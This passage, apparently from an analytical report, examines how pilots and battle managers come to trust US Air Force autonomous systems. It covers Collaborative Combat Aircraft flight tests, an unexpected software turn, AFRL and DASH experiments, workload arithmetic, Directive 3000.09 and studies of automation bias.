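More recent AFRL work examines pilots' choice of which drone to send, a decision Lyons's pilots made at the end of each scenario. *Evaluating Pilots' Autonomous Collaborative Platform Command Decisions* (Myers, 2025) describes an experiment in which pilots oversaw four drones in a simulator called ICEbox. The pilots had to destroy three enemy vehicles with cannon fire and get away before enemy aircraft arrived. Missile sites stood in the way, and pilots used a touchscreen to choose a drone to attack each one.

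Each pilot flew two 45-minute missions. In one, the four drones started identical and became different as they used fuel and weapons. In the other, they differed from the start. The researchers recorded the pilots' choices and brain activity, then asked them about their workload and how they made their choices. AFRL has described the study's design but not yet its results.

The experiment matters for research on trust because it deals with the ordinary reasons for preferring one drone to another. A pilot may pass over a drone because she distrusts it or because it has only one missile left, so researchers who want to infer trust from pilots' choices, as Lyons's team did, need to know how much each choice depends on fuel and ammunition. Drones that differ from one another may also be harder to manage, because the pilot has to keep track of what each one carries.

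*Fight's On!* (2025), an Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) newsletter, lists a continuing study of how the properties of autonomous aircraft affect pilots' decisions. It also describes a larger project that links F-22 and F-16 simulators so that pilots of both jets can fly missions together. AFRL brings in pilots for two to four days at a time, has them fly about six missions a day, records their performance and asks about their workload and stress. The team's most immediate goal for the simulators is to add models and controls for drone wingmen, so that pilots can direct a drone while flying their own jet. Beth Hartzler, who led the 2023 study at CAE, is one of the psychologists on the project.

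The project could fill some of the gaps in the smaller studies. A session in February 2025 included nine fighter pilots, so four sessions of that size would provide enough people to detect a half-point drop in trust like the one in the invented example. AFRL also plans to analyze the pilots' radio calls to measure their workload without relying on self-reports.

Neither Lyons's experiment nor CAE's two studies compared flying with drones to flying without them, so none of them could test the main worry of the pilots AFRL interviewed, that a robot wingman would give them more to do. AFRL could test this by having the same pilots fly the same missions with and without drones. Its researchers already have records of pilots flying these simulators without drones.

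## Collaborative Combat Aircraft: trust in flight tests and fielding

The Air Force has begun flying drone wingmen and has ordered production models, so its pilots will soon have to decide how far to trust uncrewed jets that carry live missiles. In April 2024, it hired General Atomics and Anduril to build competing prototypes of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, and both began flying in 2025. It gave both companies production contracts on June 17, 2026. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, they will build a total of at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The production versions are the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury.

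The Air Force wants 500 of these aircraft ready for combat by 2032 and about 1,000 eventually. If only the 150 under contract arrive by 2030, the other 350 will have to arrive within about two years, and many pilots will have to learn to work with them in that time.

The Air Force buys the software that flies the missions separately from the jets. Common government rules, called the Government Reference Architecture, let the same software run on different aircraft. A pilot who has learned how one company's software behaves in an FQ-42A could therefore use much of that knowledge with an FQ-44A, but a familiar jet could behave differently after its software changes. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are now competing to supply the software, and the Air Force plans to choose one of them in summer 2027. Pilots who get used to one of the other two companies' software this winter will then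 have to learn the chosen company's software.

Pilots assign goals to Collaborative Combat Aircraft instead of flying them. A fighter pilot might order a drone to patrol an area, and the software chooses the turns, speeds and spacing that keep it there. The pilot therefore has to trust many small choices, most of which she will not see.

### The F-22 test and the flights around it

Before a fighter pilot commanded one of the new jets, the Air Force and its contractors practiced with an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20, as a stand-in. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 from a tablet in the cockpit, in a flight the companies paid for themselves (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*). In a later test that used the government's reference software, an F-22 pilot ordered tactical maneuvers, waypoint changes, combat air patrols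 and simulated attacks (The Aviationist, *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*, 2026).

By September 2026, both new jets had flown alongside crewed fighters. *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) and *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) describe these flights as steps toward trials of real teamwork. The flights are relevant to one fear that pilots had reported to AFRL, that a drone would fly into them, but not to whether a drone would make good decisions.

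In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A in a flight test of teamwork between the two aircraft. According to ExecutiveGov, the pilot sent broad tactical instructions, and the drone's software turned them into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks in real time. Test and engineering units took part, along with the Experimental Operations Unit, whose airmen work out how to use the new aircraft. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said the flight showed the power of teaming crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

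The flight showed that a fighter pilot can give a CCA a goal and that the software can act on it. Public accounts give no figures for how many orders the pilot sent, how often the drone did something unwanted, how much of the pilot's attention it took, or how far the pilot trusted it. The pilot also directed only one drone, which is much easier than directing four.

Shield AI's program, Hivemind, carried out the F-22 pilot's orders, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. Weeks later, on October 26, the same program flew several CCAs in formation while they practiced tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes that the company did not disclose how many aircraft flew or which type. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit,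 2026) reports that a YFQ-42A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay in November. Both designs are due to take part in a larger exercise, Emerald Flag, in December.

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in California on April 6, 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss, and the type did not fly again until May 21. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), the company's president described the autopilot as a new, high-performance design.

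After the crash, a pilot would have been right to doubt every YFQ-42A with the faulty autopilot until General Atomics corrected it. She had no reason to doubt the YFQ-44A, which another company built, or the tactical software on either jet, which is separate from the autopilot that keeps the jet in the air. A pilot who hears only that "a CCA crashed" cannot make these distinctions, so squadrons also need to hear the cause of an accident.

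### A wrong turn in the first live flight

Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, gave the most detailed public account of working with one in War on the Rocks in September 2026. In the fall of 2025, his job was to fly the YFQ-42A remotely if the software needed overriding. He writes that a single keystroke changed his role from pilot to something like a dog handler.

In its first live flight, the software had the simple task of holding an altitude and an airspeed and staying inside an area marked on a map. When the aircraft neared the edge, the software had to work out which way to turn, where a human pilot would use common sense and an ordinary autopilot would follow a fixed rule. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He took over and ordered the aircraft onto a heading the team had chosen beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and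 a midair collision.

Search did not need to decide how far he trusted the software, because the team had agreed in advance what to do, the airspace was under control, and an expert on the software was on call. A fighter pilot in combat will have none of that help. Because Search stepped in, nobody saw where the aircraft would have gone next, and he does not say whether it would have left the area or taken an odd route to stay inside it.

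His article is about that uncertainty. Pilots learn to treat anything an aircraft does unexpectedly as a malfunction. This works for conventional software, which should do only what its programmers specified, and for older drones, which follow a fixed list of actions when they lose contact with their operator. But the new software can find a solution that the operator did not think of, which Search calls "machine behavior that is both correct and unexpected". Canceling every unexpected action would leave the Air Force with no more than an ordinary drone, but accepting all of them would eventually let a fault through.

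### When to cancel a surprise

Whether an operator should cancel a surprising move depends on more than the chance that it is a fault. It also depends on how much harm a fault would do and how much a good move would gain. Call the chance of a fault *p*, the harm from letting a fault run *L*, and the benefit lost by canceling a good move *G*. Canceling is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, that is, when

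*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone surprises its operator 100 times in 1,000 maneuvers and that 20 of the surprises are faults. The chance that any one surprise is a fault is then 20 percent. The right response still varies with the situation:

| Situation | Benefit of a good surprise (*G*) | Harm from a fault (*L*) | Cancel if the chance of a fault exceeds | Response at 20% |
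|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol in empty airspace | 1 | 1 | 50% | Let it run |
| Same patrol, crewed aircraft close by | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Cancel |
| Drone lures a missile away from the pilot | 10 | 5 | 67% | Let it run |

Search's flight belongs in the second row. The turn would have gained almost nothing at best and could have killed someone at worst, so he was right to take over even if the software was probably doing something sensible. Canceling a move is therefore not necessarily a sign of distrust.

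The rule suggests that reducing *L* is an easy way to make use of good surprises. With independent safety limits like those on the X-62A, the operator can let more unusual turns continue.

If an enemy decoy fools both the drone and the pilot, the drone attacks as she expected, and she has no reason to step in. Training operators to judge surprises will not help them catch these mistakes, which may be more common than surprising ones when a clever enemy is trying to cause them.

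### A manual for commanding software

Search wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising autonomous software, whichever aircraft the software flies. The service already has manuals for missions that many types of aircraft share, such as flight testing and evacuating patients. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes on operating CCAs. Search, who has reviewed them, says no existing guidance teaches an operator to judge whether a machine that behaves unexpectedly is "smart or broken".

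He rejects some easier options. Senior leaders could tell units how to use the aircraft, but he thinks the people who fight with them should decide what is useful. An instruction to "expect the unexpected" would be too vague to help. Changing the manual of each aircraft type would be slow. In his example of a routine patrol, one corner of the patrol area becomes unavailable. A human pilot flies around it, but the software may start cutting across the area to cover more ground. Today, correcting this would take a change to Air Force rules or the aircraft's manual, if it were corrected at all. With common categories for such behavior, one unit could identify the problem and pass the correction to every fleet that uses the software.

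The manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may differ from how hard they are for people. Search gives the example of software trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area. It might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops in an area of another shape, though no pilot would consider the new shape the harder change. He also wants simulators to map how reliably the software performs each task, so that operators rely on measured probabilities instead of instinct.

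He also measures difficulty by the demands on the operator's attention. A person landing one jet with a joystick can handle only that jet, while a person supervising patrols in fixed areas might manage hundreds. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to send a command only once every five minutes. The manual would rate a task as harder for the software when the task is likely to need more commands than the operator can give.

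Simulators could supply the probabilities because they can complete the thousands of runs needed to measure a rare fault far faster than flight tests can. But the results hold only for the software version tested and for conditions like the simulated ones. Search acknowledges that real sensors give worse data than simulated ones, and that ten thousand years of perfect training data would not protect a drone from a bug in its latest update.

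A pilot under attack also cannot look up a probability, so a usable manual would have to give her a short rule worked out beforehand, such as to cancel any unplanned turn within a set distance of a crewed aircraft and otherwise leave the drone alone. The Air Force would have to rewrite these rules when the software changes, which may be the hardest part of the proposal.

### Operators as animal handlers

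Search uses the dog handler as a passing comparison, but the philosopher Nathan Wood bases an account of trust on it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) argues that people who work with opaque software in war should act as its handlers, not merely its users. Soldiers cannot see into a combat dog's mind and know that it may disobey, but they can rely on it because long experience has taught them when it is likely to misbehave.

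Wood argues that trust does not require explanations. People trust one another without seeing how others reach their decisions, and pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why the animals behave as they do. Explanations can even do damage, since a system that explains itself and is sometimes wrong may lose more trust than one that offers no explanations. Wood accepts, however, that explanations can help a handler who already knows the system well.

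Handlers would therefore join while engineers are still training the software, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break the software. They would go with it on operations, help technicians find the cause of a failure, and have a say in retraining it. Wood thinks that many discussions of teamwork with machines go wrong by starting from a finished product, when even a trained dog cannot be expected to obey a new owner on the first day.

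Wood's argument is philosophical, and he did not test handlers against ordinary users. He also weakens it in a footnote, where he writes that trust from familiarity may not lead directly to better predictions, and that owners who know their pets well do not always predict the animals' behavior as successfully as people with technical knowledge. Practice may likewise lead a handler to trust a drone before she can predict its behavior well, which would be overtrust.

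Search and Wood also disagree about instinct, although both use the dog analogy. Wood wants handlers with well-trained "gut feelings", because combat leaves little time to study data. Search thinks mathematics may be more useful than intuition, because the software's tendencies come from its training and testers can measure them. Each is probably right about a different kind of failure. An experienced handler may notice that a drone is flying strangely before any display shows it. But nobody can tell by feel whether a fault happens once in 100 flights or once in 1,000, and many of the cases in the table above depend on that difference.

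The larger difficulty with the handler model is that the software, unlike a dog, keeps changing. Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, so a handler's experience with one version might not apply to the next. The Air Force could freeze the software during a deployment, but it would lose some of the benefit of fast updates. Alternatively, it could run the same set of practice missions after every update while handlers watch for changes.

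Wood acknowledges other limits to the comparison with dogs. A flaw in shared software can affect every aircraft that runs it, whereas a dog's mistake is limited to one dog. Handlers also grow fond of their animals, and soldiers have grown fond of bomb-disposal robots. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Such attachment would defeat the purpose of a CCA, which the Air Force wants partly because it can accept losing some of them. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and treating the aircraft as replaceable. This would fit the Air Force's practice of buying software and aircraft separately, as long as the service does not replace the software just as the handler gets to know it.

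### Cropsey's warning about workload

Handlers and manuals both assume that the pilot has some attention to spare. On December 1, 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, who in February had called for "high trust" teams of people and machines, told a military simulation conference that pilots may not (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He said operators already face a mental load that overwhelms them in real time, and connecting the drones' sensors to the cockpit will add more information. "I think we risk drowning people in the data," he warned.

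Years earlier, the pilots AFRL interviewed had named extra workload as their top worry about drone wingmen. Cropsey's remarks show that the Air Force still considers the problem unsolved, six months after ordering the aircraft.

How much time a pilot has to check each drone's proposals depends on how many drones she commands, and the Air Force has not settled that number. Proposed numbers have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter. In a hypothetical example, each drone needs a decision from the pilot every two minutes. Checking a drone's proposal takes her 20 seconds, while accepting it unread takes 4. She can spare 60 seconds in every two minutes.

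| Drones | Proposals every two minutes | Proposals she can check | Proposals she must accept unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

A pilot who distrusts her drones can check every proposal when she has three of them, but with eight she accepts seven of every eight proposals unread, whether she trusts the drones or not. Her trust then affects only which proposal she checks. An observer would see her relying heavily on the drones and might conclude that she trusts them. Ranes and colleagues likewise found that Army aviators relied on automation more when they were busy.

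When the Air Force sets the number of drones per pilot, it is therefore also deciding how many unchecked errors to tolerate. If the drones' proposals are right 95 percent of the time, a pilot with eight drones lets through about one wrong proposal every six minutes. A pilot with three drones who checks well lets through few or none, but she has fewer missiles with her. The better choice depends on how serious the errors are, so planners cannot make it by asking pilots how many drones they feel able to handle.

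Transparency also adds to the pilot's workload, because the more a drone shows her about itself, the more she has to read. Cropsey's answer is a cockpit like a smartphone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. He said that choosing where to point and what to shoot must become largely intuitive.

Phones are a questionable model for trust in weapons. People trust a phone's simple screen because it nearly always responds correctly to their touch, and a mistake usually sets them back only a few seconds. An equally smooth weapon display could make a poor recommendation look as sound as a good one. The display should be simple most of the time but slow the pilot down when it matters, for instance by withholding a recommendation until the pilot has checked the one sensor whose reading conflicts with it.

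### Simulation, early users and better cockpits

Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who flew in the X-62A, thinks pilots will come to trust the drones by using them, mostly in simulators. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he told a roundtable in July 2026, Military Times reported. He prefers simulations in which pilots sit in cockpits and fight simulated enemies together, because they can go through many more trials than in the air. He also looks forward to seeing the aircraft in Red Flag, the Air Force's large combat exercise in Nevada, but worries that the service will use early setbacks as an excuse to retreat.

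Kendall said that in these simulations the fighters with drones are "beating the crap out of the guys without them" and losing no crewed aircraft. He gave no supporting data, such as the number of fights, the number of drones lost, or a description of the enemy. Even if the claim is accurate, it is weak evidence about the effect of trust, because the side with drones has more aircraft and missiles and should usually win if the drones do anything useful. To learn whether trust matters, the Air Force would have to give both sides the same drones and vary something that affects the pilots' trust, such as their training or the drones' record in earlier fights.

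Simulated drones may also behave better than real ones, depending on how their designers programmed them, and pilots who practice with them could learn to trust the real ones too much. Simulations would be most useful if they included wrong turns, lost links and false targets at realistic rates, so that pilots could practice telling a fault from a clever move and then find out which it was. Cropsey also wants errors to happen in simulation before anyone risks a life, and said that the training should feel like an extension of the real operation.

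After the April crash, the Air Force stopped the flights, found the cause, corrected the software and resumed flying. Stopping was right because nobody yet knew the extent of the fault. Kendall's worry about retreat would apply to a pause that continued after the cause was known.

The Experimental Operations Unit lets some airmen work with the real aircraft early. According to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, the unit aims to learn how to use the drones while developers are still testing them, cutting the time to fielding from the usual 10 to 15 years to as little as two or three. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes an exercise in which airmen at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada flew missions with Anduril's jet and began to develop tactics and procedures. General Atomics' jet arrived at the base in September.

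This is the closest the Air Force has come to Wood's handlers. Airmen who saw the prototypes fail will know things about them that they could not learn from a finished product. They may also grow attached to a program they helped to build, as the Auto GCAS test pilots may have. They will be few compared with the pilots of a 500-aircraft fleet, so their experience will matter mainly if they can write it down or teach it, which is a good argument for Search's manual.

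Both ideas follow advice that Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, gave in 2022 at the Mitchell Institute, the think tank of the Air & Space Forces Association. Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, argued that the drones' success in combat would depend more on how well they team with people than on their weapons and sensors. She recommended that the Air Force:

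- build teams around the different strengths of people and drones
- bring operators into development and give them tools to understand how the drones will behave
- make the drones' autonomy dependable
- give pilots assured control, even when an enemy jams communications
- keep the workload manageable

The president of a company that develops autonomous technology told Penney that operators "just don't trust the systems" and that anything they would not use was only a science project. An Air Force operator said that, despite some great demonstrations, the drones were not much further along than PowerPoint in their readiness for war. This evidence comes from a few interviews rather than a survey, but it explains why Penney wanted operators involved immediately. She warned that engineers could not add teamwork to the aircraft after fielding, because it affects all the other software.

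Four years later, the Air Force has acted on part of this advice. The Experimental Operations Unit involves operators in development, and the October flight tested a pilot's control of a drone. Cropsey's warning shows that the workload is still too high. Almost nothing is public about how the drones behave when communications fail, when a pilot must rely most on what she already knows about them.

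Penney's account of the F-4 fighter suggests another remedy. In the 1960s, its designers feared that flying while operating its powerful radar would overload one pilot, so they added a second seat. Better displays and computers later let the Air Force return to one pilot in the F-15. For CCAs, the equivalent of the second seat would be to have someone who is not also flying a fighter control the drones. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* weighs control from the ground as well as from the cockpit, and Search mentions tankers as another possible place for operators.

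An operator on the ground would have more time to check the drones but would depend on a longer communications link, which an enemy might cut. She also would not share the danger of the fighter pilot the drones are protecting or see what the pilot sees. The pilot would then have to trust the operator as well as the drones. Still, a mix seems a sensible way to start, with someone on the ground supervising patrols and the pilot taking over for the fight.

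### What Directive 3000.09 asks of the human

For now, only a human operator may decide to fire a CCA's weapons, according to the U.S. Air Force release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The release describes the July 2026 test in which a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. In it, General Dale White said the aircraft can carry out the steps of an attack autonomously within limits the pilot sets. These statements are compatible only if the pilot understands those limits well enough to make a real decision about whether to fire.

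The Pentagon's general policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was last revised in 2023. It requires that people be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Personnel must also have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how to use it, and they remain responsible for it. The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each shot, generally after a special review by senior officials. The Air Force's promise about CCAs is therefore stricter than the directive, and the service could relax it without breaking Pentagon policy.

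Supporters of the directive's approach value the word "appropriate" because different weapons need different amounts of human judgment. A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles has to fire faster than a person can approve, but a drone choosing among vehicles on a road can wait for approval. Wood thinks the directive fits his handler model well because it requires both understanding and responsibility, though he adds that it does not explain how anyone should acquire that understanding.

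Search thinks that gap makes the directive of little use to the operator. It covers CCAs but does not teach anyone to judge what a machine is doing when it behaves unexpectedly. He does not want the Pentagon to add such instructions, because the limits of individual systems are too detailed for a policy that covers every weapon. The disagreement is mostly about what the directive is for. It sets out the conditions that designers and commanders should create, and it can stop a program that does not meet them. It does not help a pilot in the few seconds she has to decide, and without a manual or long practice she may meet its standard only on paper.

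Overload could also make the rule meaningless. In the constructed example, the pilot with eight drones approves seven of eight proposals without reading them. If one of those seven is an attack, the Air Force has kept its promise that a human makes the decision, but the pilot has exercised almost no judgment. Automation bias makes this worse.

Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) raises a related point from the law of war, which requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. These drones are meant to draw fire and extend the pilot's sensors, which should give her extra seconds before she decides whether to strike. With more time and better information, she may be legally required to take more care. But she gains those seconds only if she does not spend them attending to the drones. The Air Force could measure this in a simulator by comparing how long pilots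 look at a target before approving an attack, and how often they approve the wrong target, with and without drones.

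## AI advice in air command centers

The Air Force wants to pair AI with battle managers as well as pilots. Battle managers work at radar screens, on the ground or aboard a large aircraft, and decide which aircraft should attack which target, from where and with what support. The software would draft these decisions for them. The tools are fairly safe to try out because a person must approve each draft before it takes effect. But an approval may take only a few seconds, and the crews who fly the plan cannot tell how closely anyone read it.

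### How software drafts a plan

A course of action sets out the steps toward a commander's goal, who takes them, and when. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account of one Air Force experiment, gives the examples of a long-range strike and moving aircraft to another base. Colonel John Ohlund directs the team behind the Advanced Battle Management System, a network for connecting air and space forces. He points out that a bomber may be able to attack from several directions, each with its own dangers and needs for refueling, reconnaissance and suppression of enemy defenses. The number of possible plans therefore grows quickly.

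The software starts from the commander's intent, a statement of what the operation must achieve, and from tables listing each missile's and jammer's chance of defeating each target. It combines these into plans that account for fuel, time, routes and risk. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two of the tools then ranked their plans based on the situation and the commander's intent.

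To rank plans, somebody has to turn the commander's intent into numbers. In a hypothetical example, a northern route gives a strike a 90 percent chance of success and an 8 percent chance of losing an aircraft, while a southern route offers 80 percent and 2 percent. If the software subtracts one point for each percentage point of risk, the northern route scores 82 and the southern route 78. If it subtracts two, the northern route scores 74 and the southern route 76. A commander who wrote "accept moderate risk" didn't choose between those two weights, and an officer who sees only the top plan won't know that the ranking depended on the weight.

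### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the Air Force tested such tools in Las Vegas in three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Teams of programmers, most of them from private companies, had about two weeks to build a tool for one part of the battle managers' job. The second experiment covered "match effectors", the step of choosing the best available weapon for a target. In the third, the tools had to produce whole courses of action. In May 2026 a larger experiment, MASH, combined tools from the three DASH experiments.

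| Experiment | People | Software | Quality of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, June 2025 | Baseline | Average decision time fell sevenfold | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Officially on par with people, but some plans would not work |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |
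| MASH, May 2026 | Not published | Faster decisions | Analysis still under way in July 2026 |

Accounts of DASH 2 differ. Henley's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was as accurate as people and produced 30 times as many options. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team running the experiments, told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. For instance, Claude said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Both accounts can be true if some of the people's plans were also unworkable.

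In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British operators planned an airstrike, rerouted aircraft whose home base had been damaged, and protected a disabled Navy ship. Ohlund qualified the gap between 97 and 48 percent in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). His team chose problems outside the operators' normal training, gave them an hour, and kept them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Operators had about 20 pages to read beforehand and often forgot or misremembered them, while the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data for its software. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

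The comparison is also between the best tool and the typical human plan. A fairer one would include the average tool's score or the best crew's. DVIDS does not report how many operators or plans the percentages are based on. If the 97 percent means 32 good plans out of 33, the tool's true rate could be as low as about 84 percent.

The simulation also could not fully model weather, so people introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The infrared mistake from DASH 2 might therefore never have come up in DASH 3, even if the software was still prone to it.

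Most of the published figures are for the software working alone. Henley writes that the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared people alone with people using the tools, but the release gives no score for the people using them. Elizabeth Frost, an AFRL psychologist who worked on the experiments, expects that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently", according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. She may be right, but in the pooled experiments of Vaccaro and colleagues, teams tended to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was the stronger partner, and in DASH 3 the best tool was far stronger than the people.

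The evidence about trust is even thinner. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen arrived skeptical and told DVIDS that her trust grew with use, because some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and made a good foundation. Such plans are good drafts for operators who can find what is missing. DVIDS reports that operators' trust rose steadily during the experiment but gives no ratings, so readers cannot compare that rise with how well each tool performed.

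MASH matters because making an executable plan takes many steps, which Ohlund's team counts as 13, including proposing courses of action. If software did all 13, got each right 97 percent of the time, and made errors independently, only 67 percent of plans would be free of mistakes. People checking the work between steps could catch some of the errors but would slow the process. In July 2026, Ohlund said the early results showed a significant acceleration in decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*), but he gave no error rate.

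### What a fast plan costs to check

Claude concluded from DASH 2 that a human would have to check the software's plans for the foreseeable future. The software therefore shifts work from writing plans to checking them and may not reduce the total. If checking a plan takes two minutes, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the people in DASH 2 took to write three plans themselves. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 30 seconds each, one officer would need more than 50 hours to read one tool's solutions.

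Nobody would read them all, of course. An officer needs one good plan, and would probably start at the top of the list. The quality of that check then decides a great deal. Let *v* be the share of the software's plans that work and *m* the chance that the officer misses the flaw in a bad one. If she never rejects a good plan, the share of approved plans that fail is

(1 − *v*)*m* / (*v* + (1 − *v*)*m*)

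| Chance that the officer misses a flaw | Software right 70% of the time | Software right 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% of approved plans fail | 0.3% |
| 50% | 18% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 28% | 2.7% |

Careless checking does limited harm with the better software but far more with the weaker one. An officer who learned to check lightly when the software was right 97 percent of the time, on data its maker had cleaned, may keep doing so in a war where jamming and missing reports have cut its accuracy to 70 percent.

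People are also most likely to miss the flaws where the software seems most useful. The airman with no experience of electronic warfare gained a lot from a tool that could plan jamming, but he didn't know enough to notice a bad jamming plan. DASH 3 gave people unfamiliar problems and little time, conditions that make software look good but also make people worst at checking it.

Asking a program for more options doesn't guarantee a good one, because the options can share a flaw. Henley reports that, in one case in DASH 2, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, so most of that tool's errors evidently had one cause. If an officer compares ten plans that all ignore the clouds, even the best one will be bad. But repeated errors are easier to learn than random ones, so crews could come to recognize them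 if someone told them afterward which plans had failed and why.

Some decisions leave no time to check anything. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports an example that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, described at a September 2026 conference. When drones arrive in large numbers, the officer on the ground has seconds to act and worries about running out of scarce interceptors. Hiatt expects people to start inside the decision loop and end up outside it. He sells such systems, but he has a point that an airman in this position must decide how far to trust the weapon before the drones appear.

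### Advice before or after the decision

Endsley's 2015 remedy, software that criticizes a decision the airman has already made, is easy to try. It should work because the airman's judgment stays independent of the software's. Suppose an officer choosing between two options would be right 80 percent of the time alone, the software is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 decisions, the software is wrong ten times. An officer who has already decided will disagree with it in eight of those cases, and the disagreement prompts a second look. If she instead sees the advice first and accepts it in half the cases in which she would have disagreed, she questions only four of the ten errors, and six go unquestioned instead of two.

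Deciding first takes time, however. The officer and the software would disagree in 26 of the 100 cases, and the software would be right in 18 of those. She would also have to settle each disagreement correctly, and the example doesn't show whether she would.

The DASH tools work the other way around, with the software drafting a plan and the person editing it. Nguyen called the result "a solid starting point to build from", but an early suggestion can also steer the decision. Making the operators write a full plan first would lose the 19 minutes that the software saves. As a compromise, the officer could spend one minute writing down what would rule out a plan, such as infrared weapons under cloud, before she sees any proposals. Or the software could draft the routine parts of a plan, such as refueling, and only critique the officer's choice of target and weapon. The published DASH results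 include no comparison between advice given before and after a decision, though it would have been easy to add one with the operators and tools already in one room.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Either fault can cause deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the answer.

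The most relevant experiment so far tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wingtips and tail.

Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. The person answered, received advice, and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In a few rounds, the person received no advice.

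In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, and civilians 9.0 percent. These rates probably understate the bias. The researchers count 516 such rounds for cadets. Five easier rounds for each of 236 cadets, with an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, come to about 524, so the researchers' total must include the rounds in which the AI was right, about half of them. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it roughly 8 percent of the time and civilians 18 percent. The researchers' regression, which uses only those rounds, gives almost the same figures.

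Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, in 44.4 percent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. They conclude that people were much more likely to turn down good advice than to follow bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful because, if the AI was right in only half the rounds, those figures would mean that people rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice. More likely, the count includes everyone who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The researchers concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

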